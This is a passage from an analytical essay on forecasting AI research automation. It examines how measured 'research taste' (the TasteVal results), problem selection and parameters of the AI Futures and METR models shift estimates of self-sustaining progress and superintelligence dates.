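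Suppose *β* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes six months. The work then becomes 2^0.7 ≈ 1.62 times as hard. If *m* is 1, taste has doubled, and the second doubling takes 6 × 1.62 ÷ 2 ≈ 4.9 months. If *m* is 0.5, taste has grown by a factor of only 1.41, and the second doubling takes 6 × 1.62 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 6.9 months.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Months if *m* = 1 | Months if *m* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
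| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Third | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| Fourth | 3.2 | 9.1 |

With *m* = 1, infinitely many doublings would take about 32 months in total. The forecasters' simulations include limits on taste and software, so the acceleration eventually stops.

Nobody knows *m* or *β*, so the forecasters run thousands of simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. With Lifland's original ranges, 38% of simulations contained a taste-only singularity. Many of the others still reached superintelligence quickly. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. In the median simulation, superintelligence arrived five years after AI took over coding.

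In Lifland's simulations, superintelligence followed the automation of coding within three years 43% of the time. He raised this to 60% by judgement, mainly because the model left out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo called the model the best of its kind but trusted its forecast of when AI would take over coding more than its forecast of what would follow.

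### Whether the human scale extends beyond humans

The original figures imply that an AI system nine standard deviations above the median researcher would get about 45 times as much from each experiment. No human researcher is close to that level, so nobody can check whether the scale still makes sense there. The forecasters cite a survey of 12 people whose answers suggest that a standard deviation is worth about the same near the top of the human range as across the upper half. The survey is very small and covers only the human range.

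The post *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that research taste could improve well beyond the human range. It estimates that the very best researchers differ from those at the 90th percentile by perhaps a factor of ten, although their brains, genes and experience are almost the same. If such small differences have such large effects, humans are probably not close to any limit. AI systems can also differ from a typical researcher in many more ways than the best researchers do.

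The factor of ten is only an impression, and it is larger than the AI Futures Project would give. On Kokotajlo's scale, the gap between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles is a factor of about 2.3. The fact that a few scientists produce most of the important work doesn't show that their taste is ten times better, because achievement also depends on luck, money, collaborators and reputation. Differences at the top are also hard to measure, since the NeurIPS committees could barely agree on which papers were outstanding.

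A reply to the post suggests training AI beyond the human range by having it predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, more than any person could practise on. The results would also give clear feedback. This proposal relies on the prediction view of taste. On present evidence, it looks better as a long-term plan than as a reason to expect sudden progress, because models had improved only gradually when Jaffe and Sherburn tested forecasts of experimental results.

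Taste may also go out of date. Researchers develop it from experiments they know about, and it becomes less reliable as the field moves on to unfamiliar problems. Gong and colleagues found a similar effect when a model trained on older social science papers did worse on recent pitches. Very rapid progress would make old judgements obsolete sooner, though it would also supply new results to learn from. The AI Futures Model has no separate term for this loss of reliability.

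Averaging taste across a company may also give too little weight to the few senior people who choose the direction for hundreds of others. If AI overtook most researchers but not those few, the average would exaggerate how much the company's taste had improved. The forecasters had meant to replace the average with something more realistic but ran out of time. They also don't model how human and AI taste might complement each other.

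### What happens when TasteVal supplies the number

Until October 2026, forecasters had set the growth rate of AI taste mainly by judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn then measured it using TasteVal. They found that the leading models' compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points since GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025, compared with every 15.7 points before. They then ran 10,000 simulations of the AI Futures Model with the newer rate in place of Kokotajlo's figure of 8.

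| Result | Kokotajlo's estimate | TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

A rough calculation shows why the first figure moves so much. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use Epoch AI's data to estimate that a model's score rises by about 6.5 ECI points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or 6.5 × 0.69 ≈ 4.5 points per doubling. At one doubling of taste per 8 points, *m* is about 4.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.56. At one per 4.6 points, it is about 0.98. A simpler METR model takes *β* to be somewhere between 0.3 and 1. An *m* of 0.56 exceeds only part of that range, while 0.98 exceeds nearly all of it. (This borrows numbers from several models, so it explains the direction of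 the change better than its size.)

Jaffe and Sherburn call the exercise a naive extrapolation and don't offer it as a forecast. They assume that the recent rate will continue, although it is based on less than a year of models. They also assume that taste improves as fast in a company's largest experiments, which run on many chips, as it does on a single GPU. The 95% interval for the recent rate is 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original assumption of 8. TasteVal's evidence therefore favours faster growth but doesn't rule out that assumption.

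The test and the forecast are also less independent than they look. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead supported the design of TasteVal, and its early results led Lifland to raise his slope and influenced Halstead's. Kokotajlo left his unchanged because it was already higher than theirs, so citing TasteVal alongside his 51% at least doesn't count the same evidence twice.

### Whether problem selection keeps pace

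The AI Futures Project's definition of taste includes setting research directions, but TasteVal assigns every model a problem, so it doesn't test how well models choose one. To use the TasteVal result, Jaffe and Sherburn had to assume that problem selection improves as fast per ECI point as experimental taste. They say their results are upper bounds if it improves more slowly.

How much slower it would have to be can be worked out with an invented example. Suppose that experimental taste and problem selection matter equally, so that overall taste is the square root of their product. Experimental taste doubles every 4.6 ECI points, and problem selection doubles every 15.7, the rate at which experimental taste grew before December 2025. Overall taste then gains

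0.5 ÷ 4.6 + 0.5 ÷ 15.7 ≈ 0.14 doublings per point

or one doubling every 7.1 points. That is only slightly faster than Kokotajlo's 8, so most of the change in the forecast would disappear. If problem selection didn't improve at all, overall taste would double every 9.2 points, and the forecast would move later than his.

The best evidence for equal rates comes from the TasteVal tasks that hid the scoring rule. In these tasks, a model had to work out for itself what would count as success, which is a small part of problem selection. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.0, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold on the ordinary versions of the tasks and about ninefold on the versions with the rule hidden. But this compares two models on four tasks, and people had still chosen the problem.

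Direct tests of problem selection suggest slower growth. Hall and Myers found that leading models had overtaken Snyder in research design but mostly failed to match his questions. Opus 5.0 scored slightly above the best human experts on TasteVal, with a compute multiplier of 1.29, but it was not clearly better than chance at choosing between AI safety proposals. Neither test is good enough to measure a growth rate.

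Even within experimental taste, the compute multiplier began to improve faster, but final scores and forecasts of results did not. If such closely related abilities improve at different rates, there is little reason to expect problem selection, for which developers have much less training data, to improve as quickly as the fastest of them.

Choosing problems may be easier in AI research than in politics or medicine. A company that wants more capable models can judge a research direction by whether it leads to better models, so its agents would eventually get a measurable result. If so, equal rates are more plausible for the research that Jaffe and Sherburn have in mind, but their dates imply less about other sciences, where people disagree about which results they want.

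### When progress would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in human labour or training compute. They leave research taste to future work, though they mention a "lack of taste" as one reason why human labour might remain a bottleneck. In their model, more capable AI adds to research effort, research effort improves algorithms, and better algorithms make AI more capable. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of these three links multiply to more than 1:

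return to research × *x* × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 is how much ECI rises as algorithms improve, which they assume is the same as how much it rises with more computing power. The unknown *x* is the proportional rise in research effort per ECI point, and it has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.154.

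To estimate *x*, they compared two Claude models 16 ECI points apart. When the older one came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported working about four times as fast with Claude, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Even taking it at face value, *x* is only

ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09

so they conclude that progress is probably not yet self-sustaining. But this is an average, and they think the effect has been growing. If the whole speed-up had come in the last eight points, the recent value would be ln 4 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.17, which is above the threshold.

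Jaffe and Sherburn add taste as a second way for AI to help. In the original model, better AI gets more research work out of each unit of computing spent on running AI researchers. Better taste also gets more out of each experiment, by ln 2 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 0.151 per ECI point. If *k* is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, *e* the share that goes on experiments directed by AI, and *γ* the return to higher-quality AI researchers, the condition becomes

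*γk* + 0.151*e* > 0.154

In a fully automated laboratory, *k* and *e* add up to 1. With *γ* = 0.2, *k* = 0.4 and *e* = 0.6, the left side is 0.08 + 0.091 ≈ 0.17, and progress sustains itself. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers and the rest is split in the same proportions, the left side falls to 0.11, which is too low for progress to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues put *γ* between 0.15 and 0.3. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, a fully automated laboratory would meet the condition for most of that range, but one that spent a third of its budget on people would meet it only in the upper half, and would not meet it anywhere in the range if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

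The conclusion therefore depends on whether a laboratory can do without people. If people are still needed to choose problems, and paying them takes a large share of the budget, the added benefit from taste may not be enough. If a handful of people can choose problems for thousands of agents, their salaries would be a small part of the budget and the condition could still hold. But the model would then leave out the possibility that those few people can't choose fast enough.

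In the version of that bottleneck that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI might become excellent at improvements that a benchmark can measure but remain weaker at major breakthroughs or at vaguer abilities such as "vision" and "taste". If training a model takes two steps of equal cost and AI can make only one of them more efficient, the total cost can fall by at most half. Progress would be rapid at first, then stop once the other step made up most of the cost. They also accept that narrow progress might lead to broader progress, for instance if an agent optimizing for benchmark scores discovered a way for models to learn from much less data.

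### Forecasts that don't separate taste from engineering

In February 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* reduced the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to eight. Its author, Thomas Kwa, doesn't treat taste as a separate skill. He regards its early stages as continuous with the planning involved in coding, and ignores the later ones. His model tracks *f*, the share of AI research and development that AI can do, which rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People do everything else, and the work can't go faster than they do, so automation speeds it up by

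1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

or 2 times at *f* = 0.5 and 100 times at *f* = 0.99. Kwa assumed that *f* was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026. In his median simulation it passes 0.99 in 2032.

Kwa's simulations never reach full automation, an assumption he made to be conservative, not because he had identified a task that machines can't do. His forecast is therefore compatible with people choosing problems indefinitely, provided that this is a small enough part of the work. If choosing problems took 2% of research labour and AI could never do it, automation could speed research up by at most 50 times. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but people would still be in charge of the part of research that defenders of human taste care about most.

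The rest of the forecast depends on the S-shaped curve, which Kwa fits to all research work. He assumes that the tasks needing the most judgement will be automated along with the others as effective compute grows. A forecaster who thinks problem selection is different in kind would stop the curve earlier. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and warns against putting much weight on the exact dates. But he suspects that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

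Other forecasts give a probability without modeling taste. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that some AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. They also cite an August 2025 METR study in which participants estimated the probability that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

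These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Clark's system might build a successor by following known methods, which takes experimental taste but little problem selection, and it might work no faster than people. The panels forecast the pace of progress, and they answered before TasteVal scores jumped. Clark's company also sells the systems he was forecasting. Neither figure is an estimate of how good AI will become at deciding what to study.

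### Measurement, speed and principle

Some of the disagreement is about what AI can already do. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled the speed of coding at leading companies. Anthropic's staff had estimated in a survey that AI made them four times as fast, while a METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Forecasters who start from different figures will reach different dates even if they agree about everything else. Better experiments could settle much of this disagreement, and tests like TasteVal are beginning to do the same for experimental taste.

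Forecasters who agree that a model matches an expert today can still disagree about speed, because they differ over how quickly ideas get harder to find, whether companies will run short of computing power or data, and whether problem selection will catch up. Some of these questions can only be answered by waiting. Forecasters have already changed their minds about the parts they can observe. For example, Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 in December 2025 to mid 2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

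None of these forecasters gives a probability that a machine without a body, a community or a stake is unable in principle to have good research taste. In the AI Futures Model, AI eventually does all of a company's coding, because the forecasters think it unrealistic that people would always be better at some of it. Its taste then improves without any barrier at the human level. Lifland and Halstead both shift their dates later to allow for unknown problems with the model. A barrier in principle could be one of these problems, but they don't single it out.

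Suppose someone accepts the forecast with TasteVal's rate but sees a 20% chance that such a barrier rules out superintelligence. The chance of superintelligence before 2030 falls from 69% to 0.8 × 69% ≈ 55%. The median date moves later by about a year at most and stays before 2030. Replacing Kokotajlo's slope with TasteVal's moved the median by 1.6 years. For near-term dates, then, moderate doubt about whether superintelligence is possible can matter less than an ordinary disagreement about the speed of progress. If someone gave the barrier more than a 50% chance, their forecast would have no median date.

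The forecast dates also depend on which barrier someone has in mind. The constitution reading doesn't affect them, because a machine could speed up research even if its rankings didn't count as judgements. The necessity reading does affect them if it is true of AI research. If it is true only of other fields, such as those where a researcher has to handle delicate materials, the AI Futures Project could be right about AI research and wrong about superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

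A single scale for taste also suits forecasting results better than weighing their importance. It makes sense to say that a system predicts results far better than any human, but it's much less clear what it would mean to be nine standard deviations better at deciding whether understanding a disease matters more than treating it. AI companies can largely ignore this problem in their forecasts because they have already decided what they want from their research.

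The August forecasts describe what would happen if AI development went as fast as technology allows. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish between research that AI could do and research that companies actually hand over to it. So a forecast can be right about when machines become able to choose problems well, even if companies, funders or governments leave that choice to people for years afterwards.
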